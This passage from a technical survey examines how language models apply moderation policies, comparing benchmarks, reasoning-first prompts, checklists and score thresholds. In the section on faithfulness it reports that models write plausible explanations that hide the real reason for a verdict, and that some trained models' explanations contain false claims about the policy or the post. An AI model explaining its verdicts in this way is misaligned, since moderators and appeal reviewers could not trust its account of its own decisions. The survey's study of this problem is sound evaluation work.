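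The human annotators had more help than the models. Their guidelines were several pages long and included the murder question, with its correct label under the instructions criterion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that clearer prompts might help models with borderline cases. Some of the models' failures may therefore be due to their brief instructions.

### When the platform changes its rules

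A platform may also decide to permit something that models usually flag. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on rules for four imaginary settings. Each set of rules lists what is forbidden and allows everything else. One setting, a shopping site, bans all insults in its reviews, while another, an esports chat, bans insults only if they concern gender, along with certain kinds of hate and discrimination. The same 2,000 texts appear in every setting, relabelled for each one.

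GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping reviews and 0.51 on the esports chat. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model reacts to offensive words even when the rule allows them. That is plausible, but part of the drop may come from the rule itself. General insults were the most common offence in the texts, so permitting them leaves fewer violations to find, which lowers precision on its own. The share of permitted insults that the model flagged would be better evidence of whether it applies the rule.

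The other part of GMP contains texts that break several rules at once. For example, a comment that uses a national stereotype to insult a politician is both prejudiced and a personal attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 0.79 with all the labels pooled but only 0.54 averaged over the categories, because it did worse on rare violations. If a platform only needs to decide whether to remove a post, one correct label may be enough. But if it later permits insults, a model that detects only the insult in the comment about the politician will let the stereotype through.

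Three language models produced most of GMP's labels, and human experts decided only when all three disagreed. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, was among the best performers on the texts with several violations, but this may be partly because it was scored against labels it had helped produce.

Sometimes the categories stay the same and only the strictness changes. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades 4,000 chatbot prompts and replies on five levels of severity, from benign to extreme. Its strict setting allows only benign items, the moderate setting allows the lowest two levels, and the loose setting allows the lowest three. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100) on the user prompts.

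| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

The researchers gave GPT-5 written instructions for each setting. For Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, which are trained specifically to detect unsafe content, they kept the usual prompt and chose a new probability threshold for each setting. Their own model, FlexGuard, gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and the operator chooses the cutoff.

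These figures exaggerate how much the models' performance varies. Half the items are benign and the other levels are equally common, so the share of unsafe items falls from 50% in the strict setting to 25% in the loose one. A classifier with a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 17% in both settings would score 83 in the strict setting and 71 in the loose one, so this change in proportions could account for most of Qwen3Guard's 16-point fall. Llama Guard's strict score of 66.7 is what a model would get by flagging everything. But the change in proportions doesn't explain why GPT-5 did best in the moderate setting.

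A movable threshold is convenient for making a policy stricter or looser, but it can't add an exception. For example, a medical education site might permit nudity that a family site bans, and no single cut-off on a severity scale will express that difference.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested exceptions of this kind with images. Models judged each image under one policy that permits it and another that blocks it, and the paired score gave credit only if both verdicts were right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. These models are newer than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, so the problem persisted into early 2026, at least for images. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had an F1 of 59.2 but a paired score of 3.2. Its accuracy was 52%, barely better than guessing, which again shows that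 F1 can overstate the performance of a model that flags most things.

### Training on policies that contradict each other

Mishra and colleagues found that further training on fixed labels made models more likely to keep those labels after the definitions changed. One possible remedy is to train on the same text under different policies that give it different labels, so that the model can't determine the right label from the text alone. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did this with a 9-billion-parameter model that can run on a single graphics card.

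They wrote a policy of medium strictness for each of seven kinds of harm, plus four stricter or looser versions. For some harms, they then made several small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per harm. Each policy has its own labels for the same texts, so a model can't do well just by learning which texts look hateful.

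The method needs policies clear enough that each text has one correct label. To find ambiguities, the team asked a language model to paraphrase each policy without changing its meaning. An automated tool then labelled the same texts under both versions, and people reviewed only the texts whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Anyone writing a moderation prompt could use the same check to find passages that need rewriting.

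CoPE's F1 for hate speech was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. For harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o caught only 17% of the violations. Both scored 84% on Ethos, a hate speech dataset from outside the project. Most of the other tests used the CoPE team's own policies, in the same format as the training data. The team also avoided rules that require judging an author's intentions, so the results provide little evidence of how well CoPE would apply the criterion on which Gemini and GPT-5.2 did so poorly. The F1 scores also don't measure how often CoPE changed its verdict on a text when the policy required it to.

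Song and colleagues did measure that for their image model, which they also trained on contradictory policies. Their training penalised the model unless it gave an image a higher "unsafe" score under the policy that blocks it than under the one that permits it. The paired score rose from 4.8 for the original model to 72.1. Without that penalty, the trained model's F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9, so extra training data alone doesn't explain the improvement.

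### Swapping a rule and counting the reversals

A developer can test for this without a special benchmark. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that violated one or more rules in a longer list, deleted only the violated rules, and asked for a new verdict, which should have been "safe" every time. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, gave the right answer for 64% of the texts, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to accept custom policies, was right for only 36%. DynaGuard had been the most accurate of the three models with the full policy in place, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the model that responded least to the deletion.

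Qwen3-4B's 64% may overstate how well it applies the rule it was given. Its F1 under the full policy was only 27%, so it had probably already judged many of the violations acceptable, and those verdicts did not need to change. It is better to count reversals only among posts that the model judged correctly under the old rule.

The new rule should be one that a platform might adopt. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave models deliberately wrong definitions, and on a logic task GPT-4 identified the contradiction and declined to answer. That refusal is weak evidence of how a model would handle an ordinary policy change. A more realistic test would take a policy that bans all insults and add an exception for insults aimed at politicians. Models are likely to flag those insults by default, so they would have to apply the exception to classify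 them correctly.

Someone then labels a set of posts under both rules. *SingGuard* (2026) describes four possible results of an edit: a violation can stay a violation or become acceptable, and an acceptable post can stay acceptable or become a violation. The test needs posts whose verdicts should stay the same as well as posts whose verdicts should change, because a model that had only become more lenient overall would also pass more insults to politicians.

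Suppose the original prompt correctly flags 92 of 100 insults to politicians, and the new prompt passes 41 of those 92, a reversal rate of 45%. Suppose also that 5 verdicts change among 200 posts that the exception doesn't affect. That is 2.5%, about the same as the 2.4% of flags that changed when Yue reran one prompt. The exception has therefore had a real effect on the posts it covers, but the model still applies the old rule to more than half of them.

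A second swap should instead ban something normally harmless, such as links to online shops. A model is unlikely to flag these links unless it uses the policy, so the result is easy to interpret.

If few verdicts reverse, the cause may be a leftover example or a familiar label name. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, both often outweighed the definitions. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a test that replaces meaningful label names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1" but keeps the definitions unchanged. If more verdicts reverse after "harassment" is replaced with "LABEL_1", the name was probably the cause.

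## Asking for a written analysis before the label

Many moderation prompts ask the model to explain how the policy applies to a post before giving a verdict. With ordinary chat models, this usually improves accuracy somewhat, most reliably when the prompt specifies what the analysis should cover. It doesn't help every model, and in one 2026 test two models classified posts less accurately with their built-in reasoning switched on.

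### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time, based on the prompt and what it has already written, and it can't go back to revise a label after explaining it. The two templates below ask for the same fields in opposite orders.

```json
{
  "analysis": "how the policy applies to this post",
  "label": "violates or does_not_violate"
}
```

```json
{
  "label": "violates or does_not_violate",
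  "analysis": "how the policy applies to this post"
}
```

The analysis can change the verdict in the first template because the model writes it before the label, but in the second, the explanation can only justify a verdict the model has already given.

Liu and colleagues at Meta write the analysis-first case as a sum over all the analyses the model might produce:

P(label | prompt) = Σ P(analysis | prompt) × P(label | prompt, analysis)

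Here "prompt" means the instruction, policy and content together. Suppose the model reads an ambiguous post as a racist insinuation in 60% of runs and as an ordinary complaint in the other 40%. If it answers "violates" 95% of the time after the first reading and 5% of the time after the second, the overall probability of "violates" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. But each run follows only one reading, so its verdict depends mostly on which analysis the model writes. If the label comes first, the explanation can't affect it, although the request for an explanation is still in the prompt and could shift the label as any other wording might.

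*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a structured reasoning prompt improved a model's answers to a toy reasoning problem, but stopped working when the model had to state its conclusion first. That problem has a definite solution, so the effect on a judgement about hate speech could be smaller.

In most experiments, the explanation's content changes along with its position. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers write one explanation for each correct answer, then train a model to produce that explanation in both orders, before the answer and after it. A difference in accuracy between the two orders therefore can't come from a better explanation. The task involves images and questions. Tests that control for the explanation's content this well are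 rare in moderation research.

The order of the fields matters less if the model has a reasoning mode, because the model then writes its reasoning before the JSON begins. Dong and colleagues' template for GMP puts the labels before a reason of at most 20 words, but with reasoning switched on, a much longer analysis comes before both. Turning the mode on doesn't guarantee an analysis. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), GPT-5 returned no reasoning for a yes-or-no question.

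### How an analysis can help or mislead

Suppose a local news site reports that a refugee family has moved into a street, and someone comments, "Lovely. Time to buy a better bike lock." The comment implies that refugees steal, but it names no group and contains no insult. A reader has to work out from the article that the family is the target, then infer the accusation. A model that must answer with a label has to do all this internally before it writes its first word. If it writes an analysis first, it can take these steps one at a time and give the label after stating that the comment calls refugees thieves.

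The same procedure can produce a false alarm. If the comment appears under a story about stolen bicycles, a model told to look for hidden meanings may still find one. Once it has written that the comment "could be a coded reference to migrants", those words become part of its input and make the label "violates" more likely.

An analysis may also add nothing if the model merely restates the policy in the prompt, or if the content is as easy to recognise as an open death threat. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that reasoning can also harm decisions whose criteria are hard to put into words. Judging whether a joke is affectionate or contemptuous may be such a decision. A slur is easier to point to in an analysis than tone is, so the model could give the slur too much weight.

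Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason in writing before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024), a review, found that it helps mainly with mathematics and logic, and much less with other tasks. Most moderation decisions resemble neither mathematics nor logic, so there was little reason to expect large gains from it.

### Comparisons with and without an analysis

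The obvious experiment would run the same posts through three prompts that are identical except that one asks for a label alone, one for an analysis and then a label, and one for a label and then an explanation. Researchers have rarely done this with moderation data. Most compare a prompt that requests reasoning with one that doesn't, or switch a reasoning mode on and off.

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of turning on reasoning in two models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GLM-4.5, using texts that can break several of 12 rules at once. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's F1 averaged over the categories fell from 0.57 to 0.47, its average response time rose from 9.7 to 70 seconds, and it used more than three times as many tokens. GLM-4.5 also did worse on nearly all the main measures. On the other half of the benchmark, where the rules change with the setting, reasoning brought only small and inconsistent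 gains. Dong and colleagues suspect that long reasoning leads a model away from the literal rules, and they recommend switching it off for rule-based moderation.

That recommendation is broader than the evidence, which comes from only two models. One of them, DeepSeek-v3.1, helped to label the benchmark, as did Claude Sonnet 4. If DeepSeek-v3.1 did so with reasoning off, the benchmark favoured that setting. This can't explain GLM-4.5's decline, since GLM-4.5 didn't label any of the benchmark.

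*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), by contrast, found that most models classified memes better with chain-of-thought reasoning than without it. It tested them on a set of hateful memes and on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes sorted into four classes for propaganda. The largest gain was on ArMeme, where reasoning raised the macro-F1 of Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, by 0.19. GPT-4.1 was the exception on ArMeme and did slightly better without reasoning.

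Careful analysis probably doesn't explain all of the gain on ArMeme. Without chain-of-thought, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model labelled about 95% of the items "not-meme" and was right only 7% of the time. A model that fails this badly has misinterpreted the task, and a clearer instruction might have helped as much as reasoning did.

Ni and colleagues ran many more comparisons, using one dataset of hate speech on Gab, three of emotions, and one of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Ordinary chat models with 8 to 671 billion parameters predicted the annotators' majority label better with chain-of-thought than without it in 66% of the comparisons. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which had further training to reason on problems with checkable answers, beat ordinary models built on the same base in only 36%. When they were made to reason for longer, the longer version won about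 half the time. These win rates don't show how large the differences were, and the published totals combine hate speech with the other tasks.

Reasoning may help more when the model has to notice what a policy leaves out. It improved Qwen3-4B's results in the rule-deletion test described earlier, but every correct answer there was "safe", so a model that had merely become more lenient would also have improved.

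All these comparisons depend on what the model does when it isn't asked to reason. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the "direct answer" model from writing out its reasoning. They then gave mathematics and logic questions to 29 open-weight (downloadable) models and asked for the final answer alone. Depending on the benchmark, 32% to 43% of the replies were longer than 16 tokens, and about half to two-thirds of those contained a reasoning step.

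A model asked only for an answer may write out its reasoning anyway, which can hide most of the benefit of asking for reasoning. On competition mathematics, chain-of-thought prompting raised the score of Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, by only 2.7 points over simply requesting a direct answer. The gain was 16 points when researchers forced a direct answer by writing the opening of the reply and stopping the model a few words later. A moderation team could force a direct label by starting the reply with the JSON field for the label and letting the model fill it in. The difference between requesting and forcing may be smaller in moderation, because a prompt that demands a one-word label in a fixed format leaves less room for reasoning than a mathematics question does.

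Forcing an answer may also be the only way to test the most capable models without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

Some newer systems read a policy and a post in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability directly, without generating text. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested such models in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. One of them, Jev, was competitive with specialised or published systems on five moderation benchmarks and matched or beat them in several settings. Jev's results show that a system can apply written rules reasonably well without writing an analysis, but they don't show what reasoning would have added to its verdicts.

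### Telling the model what to analyse

"Think step by step" leaves the model to choose the steps. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, compared this instruction with a prompt that lists five steps, which they call Guided-CoT. They used 11,315 tweets about Jews and Israel, of which people had labelled 17% antisemitic under the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA). The guided prompt tells the model to:

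1. Break the post down to understand how the author writes.
2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, ambiguous phrasing, quotation and news reporting.
3. Check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Use the previous steps to judge whether the author's stance towards Jews is favourable.

Each model classified every tweet 30 times, and the majority verdict counted. The guided prompt beat "think step by step" on all six models in this part of the study, by between 0.03 and 0.13 in F1. The smallest Llama model (8 billion parameters) gained the most. Llama-3.1-70B had the best score with the guided prompt, 0.66, which was 0.09 higher than its score with either "think step by step" or the same policy and no request for reasoning. "Think step by step" had mixed effects. When the models answered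 once, always choosing the most probable next token, it lowered Llama-70B's F1 by 0.02.

The guided prompt also lowered Llama-8B's refusal rate to 0.07%. With the simpler prompts, the model had sometimes refused to classify posts.

Patel and colleagues removed one step at a time to see which mattered. Steps 2, 3 and 5, on hidden tone, purpose and overall stance, contributed most. Breaking the post down helped only Mistral-8B, whose F1 dropped from 0.49 to 0.44 without that step. Most models appeared to do slightly better without step 4, the explicit comparison with the definition. The prompt already contained the full definition, so this step may have done little except encourage the model to find a match. The useful steps directed the model to features of the post it might otherwise have missed.

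This result is better evidence about guidance than about reasoning in general. All the prompts, even those that did not ask for reasoning, let the model write some free text and a summary before the label, so the study has no true label-only condition. The guided prompt also includes information that the others lack. Telling a model to check whether the author is raising awareness is close to adding an exception to the policy. The same reminders might have helped as part of the policy, with no request for analysis, but Patel and colleagues did not test that.

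Another approach is to request arguments on both sides. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a "prosecutor" and a "defender" that debate a post combining text and images before the verdict. This improved hate speech detection for almost all the models tested. The defender could plausibly help prevent the false alarm in the bicycle example, because the model also has to write out the harmless reading.

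### Turning the analysis into a checklist

A checklist replaces the single analysis with separate questions. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) wrote ten yes-or-no questions about a text. The first two ask whether it targets someone for a protected trait and whether it is hostile towards them. The next six cover slurs, dehumanising language, scapegoating, calls for exclusion, wishes of harm and incitement to violence. The last two ask whether the author endorses the message rather than quoting or satirising it, and whether members of the group would reasonably feel attacked.

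The model writes a short justification before answering each question "yes" or "no". It answers each question in a separate call, without seeing its other answers, which prevents an obvious slur from influencing the answer about incitement. None of the ten questions is whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, a small program that follows a series of yes-or-no branches, turns the ten answers into a verdict. It learns the branches from texts that people have labelled.

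The researchers compared this with asking the model directly whether a text is hate speech. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | HateCheck, direct question | HateCheck, checklist | HateXplain, direct question | HateXplain, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
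| Llama 3 (1B) | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.534 | 0.519 |
| Llama 3 (3B) | 0.783 | 0.898 | 0.621 | 0.767 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.835 | 0.935 | 0.621 | 0.797 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.843 | 0.929 | 0.662 | 0.831 |
| Mistral (24B) | 0.877 | 0.956 | 0.625 | 0.802 |

Across eight models and five datasets, the checklist did better in 37 of 40 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions involved the smallest model, which may not answer the individual questions reliably enough for the tree to use.

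These gains don't come from written analysis alone. The checklist prompts included worked examples, which the direct question lacked. The decision tree was also trained on labelled data, though never on the dataset being tested. A fairer baseline would have added examples and a short explanation of the same ten factors to the direct question.

Girón and colleagues also compared the checklist with models they had fine-tuned to give only a label. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.925 on that dataset's test posts, against 0.826 for a checklist whose tree was trained on the same data. On four other datasets, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.862 and the checklist 0.885. With a larger and more varied training set, however, the fine-tuned model did slightly better on unfamiliar data too. A platform with plenty of labels for its own posts would therefore gain less from a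 checklist.

Each post requires ten calls to the model. On one workstation graphics card, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral produced all ten answers in 1.2 seconds, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma took 2.7 seconds.

A platform could also write the final rule by hand, such as flagging a post if the answers show a protected target, hostility and endorsement by the author. If the policy later banned slurs even in quotations, the team could change that rule and keep the ten questions. Girón and colleagues chose a learned tree because their datasets use different definitions of hate speech, but a platform with a single policy doesn't have that problem.

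### Models trained to reason about a policy

The methods so far rely on the prompt. Developers can also train a model on written explanations, which they have placed both before and after the label. *HARE* (2023) trained hate speech models to write the label first and then the explanation. When such a model is used, the explanation comes too late to affect the label. Training on explanations may still have improved the labels, because the same weights produce both.

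*HateCOT* (Nghiem and Daumé, 2024) is a collection of offensive posts with labels, definitions and machine-written explanations. Kath and colleagues put its size at more than 52,000 samples. In *SMARTER* (2025), Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé found that training a model on HateCOT raised its macro-F1 on HateXplain from 0.52 to 0.58. They then had the model write one explanation for each post's correct label and others for the wrong labels, and trained it to prefer the one for the correct label, which raised the score to 0.64.

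The same Llama model, trained on labels alone with the whole training set, scored 0.72 on HateXplain, well above the version that wrote explanations. On Latent Hate, a dataset about covert hate speech, the version that wrote explanations did better, scoring 0.69 against 0.62. It was trained on only 6 or 7% of the data in both cases. Explanations may matter more where the hate is indirect, but the two training methods differed in too many ways to be sure.

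GuardReasoner and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are safety models trained to reason before they answer. OpenAI's figures can't be used to work out how much that training helps, because gpt-5-thinking, the general-purpose model that gpt-oss-safeguard narrowly beat, also reasons first. GuardReasoner's small image model did very badly in the exception test described earlier, so training a model to write out its reasoning evidently doesn't ensure that it follows the rule in the prompt.

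Liu and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. When the score depended mainly on whether the final label was correct, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Much of what remained was empty or only asserted the label.

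The researchers then added two rewards, one for reasoning of a suitable length and one for its quality. To score quality, another language model checked the reasoning against criteria such as whether it followed the policy and applied each step correctly. The table shows F1 on one of Meta's internal moderation tasks.

| What training rewarded | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
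| Also suitable length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Also quality of reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Longer reasoning alone had no effect on one model and helped the other somewhat. Both improved when training also rewarded good reasoning. The margins of error are wide, with Qwen3-8B's final score between 0.51 and 0.71, and the reward for good reasoning also gave the models more information about the policy than the labels did. Still, the results fit Patel and colleagues' finding that the content of the analysis mattered more than whether the model wrote one.

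This kind of training needs few labels. On the same task, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.88 after training on the 61 posts where its repeated verdicts had disagreed, compared with 0.87 after training on all 677. For a platform that gains a few hundred expert labels a week, this may be a stronger reason to use reasoning models than any difference in accuracy.

### Whether the analysis explains the verdict

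A platform might want to show the written analysis to the person whose post it removed, or to a moderator hearing an appeal. That assumes the analysis is what researchers call faithful, meaning it gives the real reason for the label.

Models can write plausible explanations for wrong verdicts. Nghiem and colleagues needed an explanation for every incorrect label in their training data, and models wrote them when asked. A persuasive explanation written after the label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

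Putting the analysis first lets the reasoning affect the label but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites a 2023 experiment by Turpin and co-workers, who added features to prompts that pushed models towards wrong answers. The models gave those answers and wrote plausible arguments for them without mentioning the added features. In moderation, a mention of an ethnic group might push a model towards "violates" in the same way, while the model gives a hostile tone as its reason.

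Coherent reasoning can still lead to a biased answer. For *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), three researchers read 257 pieces of model reasoning from tests of gender bias. The reasoning was about equally coherent whatever kind of answer it led to, and some of it was logically correct even though the answer was biased.

Training can make the problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning wrote well-structured explanations that fitted the correct label but contained more false statements about the policy or the post. Models trained without those examples appeared to become more truthful largely because their explanations became so short that they made fewer claims.

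Some explanations are also formulaic. Patel and colleagues measured how much each model's responses varied in meaning, separately for posts it had flagged and posts it had passed. When the prompt included the policy but didn't ask for reasoning, variation differed significantly between the two groups for seven of the eight models. With the guided steps, it differed significantly for only three. The researchers welcome this uniformity because it suggests that the models were following the guideline. But the models could equally have been filling in a template, since a prompt with five fixed steps will produce similar-looking answers about almost any post.

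Readers' ratings show how good an explanation seems, but not whether it played any part in the verdict. For *HateCOT*, crowdworkers chose between two explanations based on fluency, soundness and fit with the label's definition.

A more direct test is to edit the analysis. Suppose a model flags the bicycle comment after writing that it "implies refugees are thieves". A tester can change those words to "refers to recent thefts in the area", leave the rest alone and have the model produce the label again. If the label is still "violates", the original sentence was probably not the reason for it. If the label changes, the verdict depends on that sentence, although the test can't show why the model wrote it.

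A checklist partly avoids this problem. In xList-Hate, a fixed procedure turns the ten checklist answers into a verdict, so a moderator can see which answers led to it. The model still writes a justification for each answer, which may be unfaithful, but a moderator can check a narrow claim, such as "this text contains a slur", against the post.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) makes explanations easier to check by tying them to a dictionary. The system searches a post for derogatory terms from a list, which has 3,904 entries for English, and gives the model the recorded meanings of any it finds. The model then decides whether the term is offensive in context and explains why. In human evaluation, the system did better than language models without the dictionary. A separate call looks for posts that attack a group without using any listed term. Explanations of these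 attacks have no dictionary entry behind them, so a moderator can check them only against the post.

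## How reasoning affects false alarms and confidence

A platform that removes posts automatically has to keep false alarms rare, so its engineers set the threshold high and accept that some violations get through. A prompt's accuracy at the default threshold is a poor guide to its performance at a high one. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, found that reasoning made most models slightly more accurate. But when the threshold allowed at most 1% false positives, the same models caught fewer harmful texts with reasoning than without it.

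### Reading a score with and without reasoning

The study tested five ordinary chat models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and three models trained to reason (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1). The researchers also trained one Llama-3 model further on about 128,000 safety examples with written reasoning. They used nine test datasets, four of requests to chatbots and five of chatbots' replies.

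The prompts asked only whether a text was safe or unsafe and included no written policy for the models to apply. With a detailed policy in the prompt, reasoning might help more or hurt less.

To get a score without reasoning, the researchers wrote the opening of the model's JSON answer themselves, up to the point where the label belongs. They then read the probabilities of the two possible labels as the next word:

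score = P("Unsafe") / (P("Unsafe") + P("Safe"))

With reasoning on, the model wrote its analysis first, and the researchers then added the label field and read the same two probabilities. To switch reasoning off in models that reason by default, the researchers started the answer with an empty reasoning block.

In a check on Qwen2.5-32B, the two labels' combined probability averaged above 0.99, so the score didn't rest on the negligible probabilities that Pecher and colleagues found with minimal prompts. Chegini and colleagues also varied the labels' capitalisation, and reasoning still lowered recall at the 1% limit.

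### More accurate, but worse at the 1% limit

To measure recall at 1% false positives, a tester raises the threshold until at most 1% of the harmless texts score above it, then calculates the share of harmful texts that still score above it. The table gives averages over the nine safety sets, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1%, no reasoning | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
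|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B), further trained | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3 (1B) | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |

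Recall at the 1% limit fell for all nine models. The drop was small for two of the ordinary chat models and very large for the further-trained Llama and QwQ. Accuracy rose for seven of the nine, but five of those gained 2.5 points or less.

The size of the loss also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked QwQ for a confidence figure as well as a label, reasoning lowered its recall from 30.6% to 16.8%, a much smaller drop than in the table. On some test sets, reasoning raised recall. For example, K2-Think caught 40.9% of harmful requests in AegisSafetyTest with reasoning and 28.4% without.

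In a set with 500 harmless texts, the 1% limit allows only five false alarms, so a few unusual texts can decide where the threshold goes. On XSTest, QwQ's recall with reasoning was 25.6% at the 1% limit and 92.3% at 3%. Most of the loss in recall on that set therefore came from a few harmless replies with extremely high scores. The effect went in the same direction across nine models, which is better evidence than any single figure.

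### What the difference means for 100,000 posts

Suppose a platform checks 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful and 99,000 are harmless, and the further-trained Llama performs as it did in the tests.

| Threshold and mode | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% limit, no reasoning | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 1% limit, reasoning | 138 | 990 | 12% |
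| 5% limit, no reasoning | 626 | 4,950 | 11% |
| 5% limit, reasoning | 460 | 4,950 | 9% |
| Default threshold, reasoning | 769 | about 15,100 | 5% |

At the 1% limit, both modes wrongly flag about 990 posts, but the model catches 262 more harmful ones without reasoning. At the default threshold, the reasoning mode catches 769 of the 1,000 harmful posts, but someone has to review the roughly 15,900 posts it flags, about 19 in 20 of which are harmless.

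The gap between the modes with and without reasoning narrows as the limit on false alarms loosens. A team that uses the model to select posts for human review, and can review many harmless ones, therefore has less need to avoid reasoning than a team that removes posts automatically.

### Why wrong verdicts become hard to filter out

With reasoning, most of the further-trained Llama's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without it, more fell between 0.3 and 0.7, including many of the wrong ones.

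A threshold can separate false alarms from correct flags only if the false alarms score lower. With reasoning, this model flagged 15.3% of harmless texts at the default threshold, so reaching the 1% limit meant removing more than nine in ten of those false alarms. If they had scored around 0.6 and the real violations around 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 would have removed them while losing few violations. When both score 0.99, a threshold high enough to exclude the false alarms also excludes most of the violations.

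This problem occurs when harmless texts rank among the clearest violations, and extreme scores alone don't cause it. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) points out that recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order in which the scores rank the texts. A formula that pushed every score towards 0 or 1 but kept the texts in the same order would leave recall unchanged.

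Chegini and colleagues traced how this happened in one case. A ToxicChat user asked for the script of a 60-second YouTube video about making money with AI tools. The researchers cut off Llama-3-8B's analysis after each token and measured the probability of the label "unsafe" at that point. It began at 9%, fell to almost nothing while the analysis described the video, and rose to 37% right after the word "However". The analysis went on to suggest that the topic might attract people vulnerable to scams and get-rich-quick schemes, and the probability ended at 99%.

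The request mentioned no scam. The model introduced that suspicion in its own analysis, as in the false alarm over the bicycle-lock comment.

The researchers then averaged the same measurement over many false positives, and the probability of "unsafe" also rose steadily. This is weaker evidence than it seems that reasoning generally inflates scores, because they chose only texts that the model ended up flagging. Every text in the group had to end with a high probability, and texts that started high and ended low were left out, so some rise was likely even without a general tendency.

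Chegini and colleagues found that Llama-8B flagged 1,095 safe texts without reasoning. With reasoning, it correctly passed 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 safe texts that it had passed before. Reasoning can thus more than halve false alarms at the default threshold, but the remaining ones can score so high that a stricter threshold can't remove them.

Na found a different pattern in a safety model trained to reason. A probe, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations, gave about the same confidence in "harmful" early in the analysis as at the verdict (0.67 both times). Na concludes that the verdict was set before the model wrote the analysis. The two findings may be compatible, since Na's measurement wasn't limited to false positives and used internal activations instead of the label probability. But they suggest that the climb from 9% to 99% doesn't occur with every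 text or model.

### One chain of reasoning or the average of many

Part of the explanation may be that a run's score depends on how that run interprets the post. In the earlier example of an ambiguous post, the probability of "violates" averaged 0.59 across runs, but it was 0.95 in the 60% of runs that read the post as hostile and 0.05 in the rest.

An open threat leads to the hostile reading in 99% of runs, so its average is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.94. The earlier post averages 0.59, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag only the threat. But if the tester reads the label probability after one chain of reasoning, both posts will most likely score 0.95. That score measures how well the label fits the analysis the model happened to write, and leaves out the uncertainty about which analysis it would write.

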